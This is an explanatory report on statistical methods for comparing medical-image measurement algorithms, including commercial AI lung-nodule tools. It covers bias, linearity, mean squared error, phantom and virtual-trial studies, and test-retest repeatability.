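# Statistical methods for comparing algorithms that measure quantities in medical images, and their use in evaluating medical AI

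## What a quantitative imaging biomarker is and what an algorithm comparison asks

A quantitative imaging biomarker is a number measured from a medical image that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Examples include the volume of a tumour on a computed tomography (CT) scan and the heart's ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Software, much of it now based on deep learning, does a growing share of the measuring. Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, counted 17 products on the market that find, measure and categorise lung nodules, the small spots in the lung that may be early cancers. Such products often return different numbers for the same image, and in a living patient there is rarely a way to check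 which number is right. The statistical methods for comparing them address this problem.

In *A Comparison of Lung Nodule Segmentation Algorithms* (2016), three academic groups each ran their own program on the same scans of 52 lung tumours, 12 of them artificial. Each program measured every tumour three times, from a different starting point each time. Repeat measurements by a single program varied by 5% to 8% of the average volume. When the results of all three programs were pooled, the variation rose to 37%, a standard deviation of about 3.7 ml on tumours that averaged about 10 ml. The largest tumours influence that figure most, because the volumes ranged from 0.03 ml to 66 ml. Even so, the choice of program affected the measured volume far more than the choice of starting point.

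### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from laboratory measurement. *The emerging science of quantitative imaging biomarkers terminology and definitions* (Kessler, Barnhart and colleagues, 2014) took them from existing international standards where possible. The measurand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, such as the volume of one particular tumour. An algorithm is the procedure that turns the image into a number, including anything a person has to do to start it. In the lung study, one program needed an ellipse around the tumour, another needed a single click, and another needed a small circle placed on the tumour.

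The true value is the actual value of the measurand. Researchers know it in computer simulations and in phantoms, which are manufactured objects that stand in for the body, but almost never in patients. For patients, they often use a reference standard, an accepted method that has error of its own. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods*, distinguish this from a gold standard, the most reliable method available, which everyone agrees to treat as correct. Kondrashova and colleagues compared two programs using a radiologist's final reading as the reference, but the radiologist had reached that reading with the help of one of the programs. That program matched the final reading's risk category in 75% of the people screened, and the other did so in 55%. Some of this gap may be due to the radiologist's use of the first program.

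Bias is the average difference between an algorithm's measurements and the true value. Precision is how close repeated measurements are to one another, regardless of the true value. Repeatability is precision when the patient, scanner, operator and software all stay the same and little time passes. Reproducibility is precision when such conditions change. The usual measure of repeatability is the within-subject standard deviation, which is the spread of repeated measurements of a subject whose true value has not changed. Kessler and colleagues warn against using the word "accuracy" without defining it, because people have used it for several of these properties and for a test's ability to recognise a disease.

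Some numbers that software produces from images are not quantitative imaging biomarkers. The difference between two values must be meaningful, as it is for tumour volume, where 1.5 cm³ is 1.0 cm³ larger than 0.5 cm³. The categories from 1 to 5 that radiologists assign to mammograms do not qualify because they only put findings in order. Kessler and colleagues also exclude risk scores that combine several features and do not correspond to an underlying biological quantity. A program's estimate of the chance that a nodule is malignant is therefore not a quantitative imaging biomarker, even if its estimate of the nodule's volume is.

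### From patient to number

Error can enter at every step of measuring a volume, starting with the patient, who breathes, moves and may be better hydrated on one day than on another. In positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body, the standard measure of uptake divides the radioactivity in the tissue by the injected dose per kilogram of body weight, so an error in the recorded weight causes an error in the result.

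The scanner comes next, and its measurements get worse as the object shrinks towards the finest detail it can resolve. Reconstruction software then turns the raw signals into an image, with settings that favour either sharp edges or low noise. Users do not always control which version the measuring program uses. In *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial tools and found that one switched automatically to the smoother images when it calculated a nodule's growth rate.

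Many programs differ in segmentation, the step that draws a boundary around the tumour. How a program converts that outline into a volume can also affect the result. In the study by Kondrashova and colleagues, one program measured from the centre of one voxel (one of the small boxes that make up a three-dimensional image) to the centre of another. The other measured from the outer edges and also corrected for voxels that lie only partly inside the nodule. For the nodules that both programs found, the median volumes were 35.6 and 58.8 mm³. Spheres of those volumes would be about 4.1 and 4.8 mm in diameter, so moving the boundary outward by less than 0.4 mm on every side would be enough to produce the difference. On a nodule 20 mm across, the same shift would add only about 12% to the volume.

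An algorithm comparison usually gives every program the same scans, which holds the earlier steps in the measurement fixed. This isolates the software's contribution but leaves out variation that would affect a patient's measurement in practice. The reruns in the lung tumour study all used one scan per tumour, so the 5% to 8% excludes any variation a second scan would have added. The three groups also varied their starting points in different ways. One shifted its ellipse by no more than 10% of an axis, while the others chose new points or circles independently, so the repeatability figures are less comparable than they look.

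Sometimes the chain produces no number. Jöbstl and colleagues excluded 55 of their 795 examinations because at least one tool rejected them. One tool rejected 42 that all the others accepted. The results apply only to the 740 examinations that every tool accepted, and a hospital would also want to know about the other 55.

### The QIBA working groups and three kinds of study

The Radiological Society of North America set up the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) in 2007 to bring together researchers, clinicians, manufacturers and regulators. Its committees soon found that they were describing measurements inconsistently. The wider literature was inconsistent too. Kessler and colleagues criticize authors who report a correlation coefficient as "accuracy", although correlation shows only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and it rises when the patients in the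 study differ more from one another. QIBA and the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering therefore sponsored a workshop on metrology, the science of measurement. This effort led to three working groups, on terminology, technical performance and algorithm comparison.

Their papers appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015. The terminology group supplied the definitions above. The technical performance group's paper, *Quantitative imaging biomarkers: a review of statistical methods for technical performance assessment* (Raunig, McShane and colleagues, 2015), set out how to study linearity and bias, repeatability, and reproducibility. Earlier studies had used such different designs and measures that combining their results or planning new studies from them was hard or impossible. *Metrology Standards for Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers* (Sullivan, Obuchowski and colleagues,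 2015) reviewed the main concepts for radiologists. QIBA also published "profiles", which tie a claimed level of performance to a fixed procedure. It was later in transition to a Quantitative Imaging Committee (*Delivering a Quantitative Imaging Agenda*, 2023).

Obuchowski, Reeves and colleagues (2014) wrote the paper closest to this report's subject, *Quantitative imaging biomarkers: A review of statistical methods for computer algorithm comparisons*. They observed that developers had produced many measuring techniques but had paid little attention to validating and comparing the algorithms behind them. They grouped study designs by what the investigator knows about the true value of the quantity being measured.

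In some studies the investigator knows the true value. These include studies of phantoms and digital reference images, and zero-change studies, in which a patient has two scans a few minutes apart. Nobody knows the volume of the patient's tumour, but it cannot have grown in that time, so the true change is zero and any change the algorithm reports is error. Other studies use a reference standard in place of the true value, and the investigator may ask, for example, whether a new algorithm is equivalent to the accepted method. When neither is available, investigators can still study how closely algorithms agree and how precise each one is.

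Images for which the true value is known are usually less realistic. The three lung programs agreed better on the artificial nodules than on those in patients, so a phantom study alone would have overstated their agreement in patients. Kessler and colleagues point out that an investigator can measure bias in a phantom and precision in patients. They advise caution in combining the two results, because the algorithm's settings and the measurement conditions may have differed.

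### A model of measurement

A short equation underlies most of the methods:

measurement = intercept + slope × true value + random error

Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, use this form, with a random error that averages zero and follows a normal distribution. Its standard deviation, when the measuring conditions stay the same, is the within-subject standard deviation. The intercept is a fixed amount that the algorithm adds for everyone. The slope is the amount by which the average measurement rises when the true value rises by one unit. Some authors call the intercept "the bias", but the two coincide only when the slope is 1. In general,

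bias = intercept + (slope − 1) × true value

An algorithm that measures ejection fraction with an intercept of −5 and a slope of 1.1 has zero bias at a true value of 50, but on average it reads 2 points too low at 30 and 2 points too high at 70. Over a group of patients centred on 50, these errors would cancel and the average bias would be zero. A similar pattern appeared with the artificial lung nodules, where one program tended to underestimate the small ones and overestimate the large ones, and another did the reverse.

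The model also shows why repeat scans cannot reveal bias. When the same algorithm measures a patient twice, a few minutes apart, subtracting one measurement from the other cancels both the intercept and the slope times the true value, leaving only the difference between two random errors. If an algorithm added 4 points to every patient's ejection fraction, no number of such studies would detect it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the intercept and slope must be estimated from studies where the true value is known, such as phantom studies.

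Once someone has estimated the slope and intercept well, it is fairly easy to correct a measurement by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the slope. The random error remains, also divided by the slope. Liu and Jha base their ranking of methods on this difference, since a user can recalibrate a method that is consistently off but cannot subtract its noise.

Whether it is reasonable to assume a linear relationship between measured and true values depends on the quantity being measured. Liu and Jha argue that PET scanners behave as linear systems, that many reconstruction methods are linear or nearly so, and that measuring the average uptake in a region is linear too. The case for linearity is weaker for tumour volume, because a boundary drawn slightly too far out inflates small nodules by a larger percentage than big ones, which produces a curve over a wide range of sizes. The curve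 is not a serious problem if it always rises and its form is known, because the analyst can then transform the measurements to make the relationship linear.

### Four questions that sound alike

People who ask which algorithm is best may want to know which one comes closest to the truth. For the lung programs, this could be checked only on the artificial nodules, whose true volumes were known. The average errors there were −0.138, −0.069 and +0.046 ml. The program with the smallest average error was also the least consistent. Its results varied by 7.9% between reruns, compared with 4.6% for the most consistent program. This example illustrates how the two criteria can favor different programs, but it is weak evidence for ranking them. There were only 12 artificial nodules, and the order of the biases changes when they are expressed as percentages of the true volume.

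A hospital that is about to change supplier also needs to know whether one algorithm can replace the other in the same patient. The two programs in Kondrashova and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.95, but if one measured a nodule at 35.6 mm³ this year and the other measured it at 58.8 mm³ next year, the nodule would seem to have grown by 65% even if it hadn't changed. Jöbstl and colleagues treated anything below 25% as no relevant growth. Such differences between programs are a reason to use the same software at every visit, as the lung tumour study recommends.

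Whether the number helps a diagnosis is a further question. Kondrashova and colleagues found that their two programs put 38% of participants in different risk categories, partly because the programs measured nodules differently and partly because they did not find the same ones. In the comparison by Jöbstl and colleagues, the three tools showed no significant difference in average diameter or volume. Yet the British Thoracic Society's guidelines recommended a follow-up scan after one year for 14% of one tool's nodules and about 5% of another's. That recommendation applies to solid nodules between 5 and 6 mm long, so a difference of a fraction of a millimetre can change whether a nodule qualifies. The tools had also picked out partly different nodules, so differences in measurement may not fully explain the gap. Under guidelines from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists,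 the recommendations did not differ significantly between tools, but those guidelines applied to fewer than 100 nodules per tool. A changed recommendation also does not necessarily mean a worse outcome for the patient, and judging that requires knowing who turned out to have cancer.

### Algorithms A and B

An invented example with two algorithms, A and B, illustrates all four questions. Both measure ejection fraction, in percentage points, and both have a slope of 1. A has a bias of +4 and a within-subject standard deviation of 2. B has no bias and a within-subject standard deviation of 4. The patients' true values have a standard deviation of 10, which matters because some measures of agreement depend on how much the patients differ.

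| | Slope | Bias | Within-subject standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1 | +4 | 2 |
| Algorithm B | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If a patient's true ejection fraction is 50 and the errors are normally distributed, 95% of A's readings will fall between about 50 and 58, and 95% of B's between about 42 and 58. A almost always reads too high, but by a similar amount each time. B is right on average, but a single reading may be 8 points off in either direction, and most patients get only one reading. Which algorithm is better?

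## Tests with a known true value: bias and linearity

When investigators know the true value, they can choose between A and B partly by subtracting it from each reading and comparing the errors. The true value is rarely known in patients, so investigators make objects for which it is known. They mould the objects in plastic, draw them into images, or simulate both the objects and the scanner. Each approach leaves out something that happens in a hospital.

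### Three sources of a known true value

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scanned an artificial chest for this purpose and released the images to the public. According to The Cancer Imaging Archive's *FDA phantom data* (2012), the investigators attached synthetic nodules to artificial blood vessels inside the chest or suspended them in foam. They made ten scans with each combination of scanner settings. To find a nodule's true volume, they weighed it three times and divided its average weight by its density. Two nodules with a nominal diameter of 5 mm had volumes of 71 and 62 mm³, while a perfect 5 mm sphere has a volume of 65 mm³. An investigator who calculated the true volume from the nominal diameter would have found a bias of about 8% in an algorithm that measured the first nodule perfectly.

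This phantom has no lung tissue, only air between the vessels. It doesn't breathe, and nobody moved it during the ten repeats, so the repeats show the effect of scanner noise but not of small changes in a patient's position. Other teams have varied the nodules. D'hondt, Kellens and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute ground truth-based validation of computer-aided nodule detection and volumetry*, used 3D-printed nodules in six diameters from 4 to 9 mm, which covers the sizes where screening programmes have to make decisions.

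Digital reference images are computer-generated images with the true value built in. The simplest contain only geometric shapes. More realistic ones start from a patient's scan. In *Synthetic Lung Tumor Data Sets for Comparison of Volumetric Algorithms*, Peskin, Dima and colleagues (2009) embedded tumours of known volume in different surroundings within real lung scans, because phantoms lack many of the difficulties real lungs present.

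A tumour inserted into a finished image has not passed through the scanner, so whoever inserts it has to imitate the blur and noise of a real one. Inserting it into the raw data, before reconstruction, avoids part of this problem. An invitation on QIBA's *VolCT* page describes a 2016 challenge that used one raw-data method and two that worked on finished images. The phantom held physical nodules as well as inserted ones, which makes it possible to check whether programs perform similarly on both.

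Developers also use digital images to check that a program calculates what it is supposed to calculate. Mattiussi and Ghotra (2026), in *QICOM*, tested software that computes radiomic features, which are numbers that describe the shape, brightness and texture of a region. Its results matched the reference values for all 482 entries on a digital phantom and all 1,622 entries on a CT scan. But those 1,622 entries came from a single scan processed in five ways, and the region's outline was supplied with the scan. Two programs that start from the same outline should agree on its volume to several decimal places. If blur has made the outline too large, both volumes will be wrong by the same amount, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Agreement between two programs' calculations on one image is therefore weaker evidence than a small error against a known true value. Mattiussi and Ghotra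 describe their result as computational agreement and say that studying repeatability and reproducibility would require physical phantoms and more scans.

### A virtual trial, step by step

A virtual imaging trial simulates both the patients and the scanner. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for PET. *EQUIP-RPT* (Li, Uribe and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hypothetical trial that compares how well two scanners measure the concentration of a radioactive cancer drug in organs and tumours. The scanners use single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), which is related to PET and maps a radioactive substance from the gamma rays it gives off.

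The investigator first generates a population of simulated patients. Their anatomy comes from XCAT, a computer model of the body whose build and organ sizes can be varied. Clinical records are used to choose realistic numbers, sizes and positions for the tumours, and the amount of drug in each. Because the investigator sets the concentration in every region, the true values are known.

The next step is to simulate the scanner. The most faithful simulations follow individual particles through the body and into the detector, including those that scatter on the way, but they are slow. Li and colleagues report that a whole scan typically takes hours to days with GATE, one of these programs. Faster programs replace the individual particles with equations for their overall behaviour and can produce a PET image in minutes, though they may be less accurate. With either kind, the investigator can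 scan the same virtual patient many times with fresh random noise. Scanning a real patient that often would expose them to far too much radiation.

The simulated data then go through reconstruction and measurement, as they would in a hospital. A setting that suits one scanner may work poorly for another, which can accidentally make the comparison unfair, so Li and colleagues recommend tuning each competitor separately by a criterion chosen in advance. Finally, the investigator compares the measurements with the true values.

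Li and colleagues rate simulation as cheap and easy to control but only moderately realistic, and studies of patients as more realistic but expensive and hard to control. Physical phantoms fall in between.

### Bias, mean squared error, and a first verdict on A and B

Bias can differ from one true value to another, so the full definition refers to a particular value:

bias at a true value = average measurement of objects with that value − the value itself

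percent bias = 100 × bias ÷ true value

A bias profile shows the bias at each true value across the clinically relevant range. Li and colleagues consider it generally more informative than a single number. The earlier algorithm, with an intercept of −5 and a slope of 1.1, has an average bias of zero in patients whose true values average 50, but +1 in patients whose true values average 60. Anyone who reports an average bias therefore has to say which population it applies to.

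Bias also leaves out random error. To combine the two, split the error of a single measurement into two parts:

measurement − true value = (measurement − average measurement) + (average measurement − true value)

The first part is random error and the second is bias. Now square both sides and average over many repeats. The cross term disappears because the random error averages zero, which leaves

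mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance is the square of the within-subject standard deviation when measurements are repeated under unchanged conditions. The root mean squared error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and this variance, and it has the same units as the measurement.

| | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
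| Algorithm A | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Algorithm B | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Algorithm A, after subtracting 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

B does slightly better on this measure, but A would do better if its bias were below about 3.5 points, and A does much better once its bias is corrected. The correction uses a bias estimated in a phantom, and the bias in patients may be different. Even so, subtracting 4 points would leave A ahead of B as long as A's true bias in patients is between about 0.5 and 7.5 points.

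Mean squared error gives squared bias and variance equal weight, but users may care more about one than the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of PET scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. If the goal is to separate people with the build-up from people without it, a bias that is the same in both groups does little harm, and precision matters more. A doctor calculating a radiation dose, however, needs the absolute number to be right.

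For a whole population, investigators average the mean squared error over the true values that occur in it. This average includes errors that cancel out in the average bias. For example, when patients' true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the algorithm with the slope of 1.1 has an average bias of zero but an average squared bias of 1. A reader therefore can't always calculate the overall error from a published average bias and average variance.

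### Testing linearity

To test linearity, an investigator measures objects at several true values, preferably several times each, and plots the measurements against the truth. Regression then finds the straight line that fits best, and this line's slope and intercept are estimates of the slope and intercept in the measurement model. Whether a straight line is good enough is a separate matter. One common check adds a squared term,

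measurement = intercept + slope × true value + curvature × (true value)²

and asks whether the curvature differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The size of the bend matters too, since a small study can miss a serious bend and a very large one will detect a trivial one.

A high R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a fitted straight line accounts for, does not prove that the measurements are linear in the true value. Suppose an algorithm returned the square of the true value, so that objects of size 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 were measured as 1, 4, 9, ..., 100. A straight line fitted to those ten points has an R² of 0.95, even though the relationship is curved. A plot of the errors against the true values would clearly show the curve.

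The slope is especially important when doctors are interested in change. Subtracting an earlier measurement from a later one gives

measured change = slope × true change + difference between the two random errors

The intercept cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. If a patient's ejection fraction falls from 60 to 50, algorithm A measures 64 and then 54 on average, so its average measured fall of 10 points is correct. An algorithm with a slope of 0.8 measures a fall of 8 points on average, so a clinic that acts on falls of 10 points or more would usually miss this patient. The constant bias cancels only if it is the same on both occasions, which is another reason not to switch software between visits.

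For percentage change, the situation is reversed. A slope of 0.8 with an intercept of zero shrinks both measurements by the same proportion, so the percentage change is still correct, but a constant bias distorts it. If a tumour grows from 1.0 to 1.5 ml and the algorithm adds 0.2 ml to each measurement, the measured growth is from 1.2 to 1.7 ml, or 42% instead of 50%. Doctors usually judge tumour growth in percent, so even a small constant bias is worth checking for, particularly when the tumour is small.

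### Why volumes call for percentages or logarithms

If a program draws a tumour's boundary slightly too far out, it overestimates the volume by more cubic millimetres for a large tumour than for a small one, because the large tumour has more surface. The percentage error is smaller for the large tumour. For example, a boundary 0.2 mm too far out all round adds 17 mm³ (26%) to a sphere 5 mm across and 256 mm³ (6%) to a sphere 20 mm across.

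In the FDA's collection, the true volumes of the solid spherical nodules range from 64 mm³ to 33,781 mm³. A 10% error is about 6 mm³ for the smallest nodule and 3,378 mm³ for the largest, so a mean squared error in cubic millimetres would depend almost entirely on the largest nodules. Using percent errors gives the nodules more equal weight.

Logarithms do much the same, and they treat over- and underestimates more evenly. If a program doubles one volume and halves another, its percent errors are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, but on a log scale the two errors are equal and opposite. If a plot of log measurement against log truth is a straight line with a slope of 1, the percent bias is the same at every size. But zero has no logarithm, so the investigator must decide separately what to do when a program finds no nodule.

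The errors vary with nodule size on both scales, so a single percentage for a mixed set depends on how many small nodules it contains. Investigators therefore often report results by size.

### What phantom studies of lung nodules found

QIBA compared programs in its 3A public challenge, using scans that the FDA had made of synthetic tumours in a chest phantom. *Algorithm variability in the estimation of lung nodule volume* (Athelogou, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. Participants ran their own semi-automated programs. Users could correct the program's tumour outline in type 2 programs but not in type 1.

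The analysis focused especially on tumours that met the QIBA profile. In another abstract for the challenge, Peskin, Dima and colleagues (2016) state that the profile covers solid nodules larger than 10 mm, with a density above −630 Hounsfield units (HU), in image slices no thicker than 2.5 mm. HU is the CT scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Within those limits, volumes should vary by less than 15%.

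| | Tumours within the profile | All tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements within 15% of the true volume | 84% | 61% |
| Lowest and highest share for any one algorithm | 66% and 93% | 37% and 84% |
| Repeatability coefficient | 9.0% | 18.4% |

The second column includes the tumours in the first, so the results for tumours outside the profile must have been worse than the "all tumours" figures. Two repeat measurements differ by less than the repeatability coefficient 95% of the time. Dividing the coefficient by 2.77 gives a within-subject standard deviation of 3.2% for tumours that met the profile. Random error of that size alone would have put almost every measurement within 15% of the true value, but 16% of them were further off. This suggests that the programs were consistently wrong about particular tumours, which repeating the measurement would not have revealed.

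Athelogou and colleagues found that the type of program made little difference to bias but affected precision, which was better on average for type 1, possibly because users who can correct an outline may correct it differently each time. Precision also improved with tumour size and was worse for irregular shapes. Athelogou and colleagues concluded that the results support QIBA's claim about repeatability for nodules within the profile. This conclusion is fair, but many decisions in lung cancer screening concern nodules of around 6 mm, well below the profile's 10 mm minimum.

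The 3A challenge compared programs, while a larger phantom study used one program and varied the scans. It produced about 40,000 volume measurements of 48 nodules under 72 imaging protocols. The nodules were 5 to 20 mm across, in four shapes and three densities. The main sources of error were nodule size, the combination of slice thickness and collimation (the width of the slices in which the scanner collects its data), and chance differences in how the nodule touched a vessel or the chest wall. Radiation exposure did not affect repeatability, which is reassuring for low-dose screening.

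When the investigators grouped the measurements by nodule size and slice settings, the standard deviation ranged from 3.9% to 28% and the root mean squared error from 4.4% to 68%. Mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Since no group had a standard deviation above 28%, the group with an error of 68% must have had a bias of at least about 62%. The study still reported strong linearity across all the data. This is possible because a straight line can fit a wide range of sizes well and still have large percentage errors for the smallest nodules.

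Thin slices removed most of this bias. Bias was within 3% in either direction for 5 mm nodules on slices up to 0.8 mm thick, and for 20 mm nodules even on 5 mm slices. Among nodules and scans that met the QIBA profile, the root mean squared error was no more than 5%. Here too, the cases that meet the profile are the easier ones, though hospitals can also use the profile to choose scanner settings.

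In *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of test into a routine check. Their own program measured 15 artificial nodules, from 3 to 12 mm across, in a chest phantom. They tried 13 ways of reconstructing the images and repeated each four times, moving and turning the phantom slightly between repeats. They accepted a reconstruction if the average volume error was within about 20% and the repeatability coefficient was close to QIBA's figure of roughly 15%.

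Average errors ranged from −7.1% to +6.7% for solid nodules. Subsolid nodules, which are fainter on a scan, were harder to measure. For the denser of two subsolid types, average errors ranged from −14.7% to +5.8% in nodules of at least 5 mm. For the fainter type, they ranged from −27.1% to −12.1%, so the program underestimated these nodules on average and sometimes missed the 20% target. Nodule size and the reconstruction kernel, the setting that balances sharp edges against low noise, affected the average error most. Slice thickness and spacing mainly affected the scatter.

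Two features of the design make the figures less certain than they look. First, the program uses a density threshold to separate each nodule from its surroundings, and Siddiki and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same phantom scans they used to evaluate the program. They did not tune the thresholds for each size or setting, but a lower threshold made the subsolid nodules measure larger and a higher one made them measure smaller, so some of the low bias may come from that choice. Second, they scanned the phantom only four times at each setting. With normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from four measurements runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Pooling results across nodules and settings helps, but ranking individual settings by repeatability requires more than four scans each.

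None of these studies shows how current commercial AI products would rank. LUNOVO26, a public benchmark run by two imaging alliances and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, aims to compare academic and commercial AI programs on nodule volume. Its organisers say that no public challenge had assessed the measurement of nodule size, but QIBA's 3A challenge had, although it did not focus on AI. The benchmark opened on 31 March 2026 with a trial phase in which developers could test their software on a small set of scans (LUNOVO26, *Announcements & News*, 2026).

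### The objection that phantoms are too simple

All these results come from objects that are easier to measure than tumours. Manufactured nodules mostly have uniform density and clean edges, while a real tumour may fade into inflamed lung. The three programs in the earlier lung tumour study agreed better on artificial nodules than on real ones, and the figures from the 40,000 measurements are presented as a bound on what is achievable in patients. A program that does badly on a phantom is unlikely to do better in a patient, so phantom tests are more useful for ruling programs out than for approving them. Two good programs could also rank differently in patients than on phantoms if one of them measures tumours with ragged edges more accurately.

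Virtual trials partly solve this problem. The investigator can give the simulated patients different builds, simulate their breathing, and make the uptake of the drug uneven within each tumour, and still know the true value. But the investigator must then show that the simulation resembles reality in the respects that matter. Liu and colleagues describe three tasks: checking that the software solves its equations correctly, checking that the equations represent the real system, and stating how uncertain the predictions are. They consider validating virtual trials an open research problem.

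*Virtual Theranostic Trials* (2026), a paper on simulated trials of treatments that pair imaging with radioactive drugs, cites the FDA's VICTRE project as a precedent. VICTRE simulated breast imaging and reproduced clinically meaningful conclusions. This is encouraging, but VICTRE tested how well images reveal lesions, and in real patients a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is cancer. Investigators seldom have a comparable way to establish the exact volume of a tumour or the concentration of a drug inside it. They can check a simulated scanner against a physical phantom, as Li and colleagues recommend, but this does not test the simulated patients, who are the main reason for running a virtual trial.

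The example by Li and colleagues is also limited by its assumptions about drug uptake. To keep a poor analysis program from distorting the comparison of scanners, they propose a mathematically optimal method of measurement that uses the same assumptions that generated the virtual patients. This shows the best that each scanner could do if those assumptions were true. In real patients the assumptions will be at least slightly wrong, and the scanner that did best in the comparison may no longer do best if it depends on them more heavily than the others.

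## Repeatability and reproducibility

In a zero-change study, each patient has two scans within minutes. This shows directly how much an algorithm's measurements vary in real patients, which phantoms and simulations do not. The Cancer Imaging Archive holds the scans from one such study, in which 32 people with lung cancer each had two chest CT scans within 15 minutes. Three radiologists measured the tumours on both scans and, in another session, measured those on the first scan again.

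Reading the same scan twice shows only how consistent the radiologist is. A second scan adds variation from image noise, breathing and perhaps a slightly different position on the table. The archive uses "repeatability" for the second reading and "reproducibility" for the second scan, but under QIBA's definitions the second scan tests repeatability, because the conditions stayed the same. Checking what an investigator repeated is therefore safer than relying on the term.

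The scans also have to be close together in time, because any real change in the patient between scans counts as error and makes the algorithm look worse. However, Ye and colleagues note that one type of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which follows an injected contrast agent through the tissue, usually requires a wait of at least 24 hours before the next scan.

### From two scans to a repeatability coefficient

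In a zero-change study, a patient's two measurements differ only by their random errors. The two errors are independent and have the same variance, so the variance of the difference is twice that of a single measurement. Half the squared difference therefore estimates the within-subject variance from one patient. Averaging over all patients and taking the square root gives

within-subject standard deviation = √(sum of squared differences ÷ (2 × number of patients))

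Suppose algorithm A measures five patients twice and the differences are 2, −3, 1, −4 and 3 points. The squared differences add up to 39. Dividing by twice the number of patients gives 3.9, and the square root of that, about 2 points, is the within-subject standard deviation. A real study needs far more than five patients, but the calculation is the same.

If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of the differences lie within 1.96 of their own standard deviations, which are √2 times the within-subject standard deviation. This gives

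repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × within-subject standard deviation = 2.77 × within-subject standard deviation

The repeatability coefficient is 5.5 points for A and 11.1 points for B. If a patient's measured ejection fraction falls by 10 points between visits, A's reading is good evidence of a real fall, but the same fall measured by B could easily be measurement error. B had the slightly smaller mean squared error, but A is better for following a patient over time, because its bias of 4 points is the same at both visits and so doesn't affect the measured change.

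The coefficient limits false alarms to 5% of unchanged patients, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will detect a real change as large as the coefficient. When the true fall is 10 points, A measures a fall of more than 5.5 points about 94% of the time, while B measures a fall of more than 11.1 points only about 42% of the time. Danzer, Eveslage and colleagues (2023) derive the general formula in *A statistical framework for planning and analysing test-retest studies*. A real change of four times the within-subject standard deviation, which is 8 points for A and 16 for B, is detected about 81% of the time.

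### When error grows with size

A single within-subject standard deviation makes sense only if the error is about the same for every patient. For tumour volumes it usually isn't. Plotting each pair's difference against its average shows the problem, because the points fan out as the volumes increase. The usual remedy is the within-subject coefficient of variation, which is the within-subject standard deviation divided by the mean. Ye and colleagues calculate it from the logarithms of the measurements:

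within-subject coefficient of variation = √(exp(within-subject variance of the logarithms) − 1)

For small errors, multiplying the coefficient of variation by 2.77 gives a repeatability coefficient in percent, so a coefficient of variation of 5% means that a change of less than about 14% could be error. This approximation fails for large errors. A coefficient of variation of 36% would give a repeatability coefficient of 100%, which no decrease in tumour size could exceed. On the logarithmic scale, the same error means that a second measurement of an unchanged tumour will usually be between 62% lower and 163% higher than the first.

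*Assessing the impact of nodule features and software algorithm* shows that nodule size can affect repeatability. The study used scans from patients who were about to have a needle biopsy and had practised holding their breath. Each of 107 lung nodules, none more than 20 mm across, was scanned four to six times within minutes, and two algorithms measured all of them. The median coefficient of variation was 4.6% for one algorithm and 8.7% for the other.

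For nodules of at least 13 mm, the two algorithms had almost equal median coefficients of variation, 5.0% and 5.2%. For nodules between 6 and 8 mm, the medians were 6.5% and 17.4%. A coefficient of variation of 17.4% corresponds to a repeatability coefficient of roughly 48%, so the second algorithm could not reliably detect 25% growth in a typical nodule of this size. The medians also make both algorithms look more repeatable than they are, because the errors are skewed. With the second algorithm, a quarter of the nodules between 6 and 8 mm had a coefficient of variation above about 28%.

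The more repeatable algorithm also failed more often. It correctly outlined 115 of 169 eligible nodules, while the other outlined 133. The comparison covers only the 107 nodules that both could outline, so it doesn't account for the additional nodules the second algorithm could measure.

### How many patients a test-retest study needs

Most repeatability coefficients come from small samples. When each patient has two scans, the quantity

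number of patients × estimated variance ÷ true variance

follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are patients. For 35 patients, 95% of this distribution lies above 22.5. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the repeatability coefficient is therefore the estimate multiplied by √(35 ÷ 22.5), or 1.25. If a study of 35 patients estimates A's coefficient as 5.5 points, the true figure could be as high as 6.9. An investigator who wants to show that the coefficient is below some limit should compare the limit with the upper bound, since the estimate alone will be too low about half the time.

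Danzer and colleagues work out how this uncertainty affects later patients. If the estimate is too low, doctors will mistake more than 5% of unchanged patients for changed ones. The last column of the table, calculated with their formula, gives the lowest share of unchanged patients that doctors will correctly classify in all but the unluckiest 5% of studies.

| Patients scanned twice | Upper bound on A's coefficient if the estimate is 5.5 | Unchanged patients correctly classified |
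|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 78% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 85% |
| 35 | 6.9 | 88% |
| 54 | 6.6 | 90% |
| 139 | 6.2 | 92% |

Danzer and colleagues note that studies commonly have around 10 or 20 patients. An earlier simulation study by Obuchowski and Bullen recommended 35, because with that number the average share of unchanged patients correctly classified is within one percentage point of the intended 95%. Danzer and colleagues object that a single study can be further from 95% than the average is. With 35 patients, there is a 40% chance that the share will be below 94%. The objection is sound, although few doctors would notice the difference between 94% and 95%. Larger errors are more worrying. One in twenty studies of 35 patients will produce a cutoff that gives false alarms in about 12% or more of unchanged patients.

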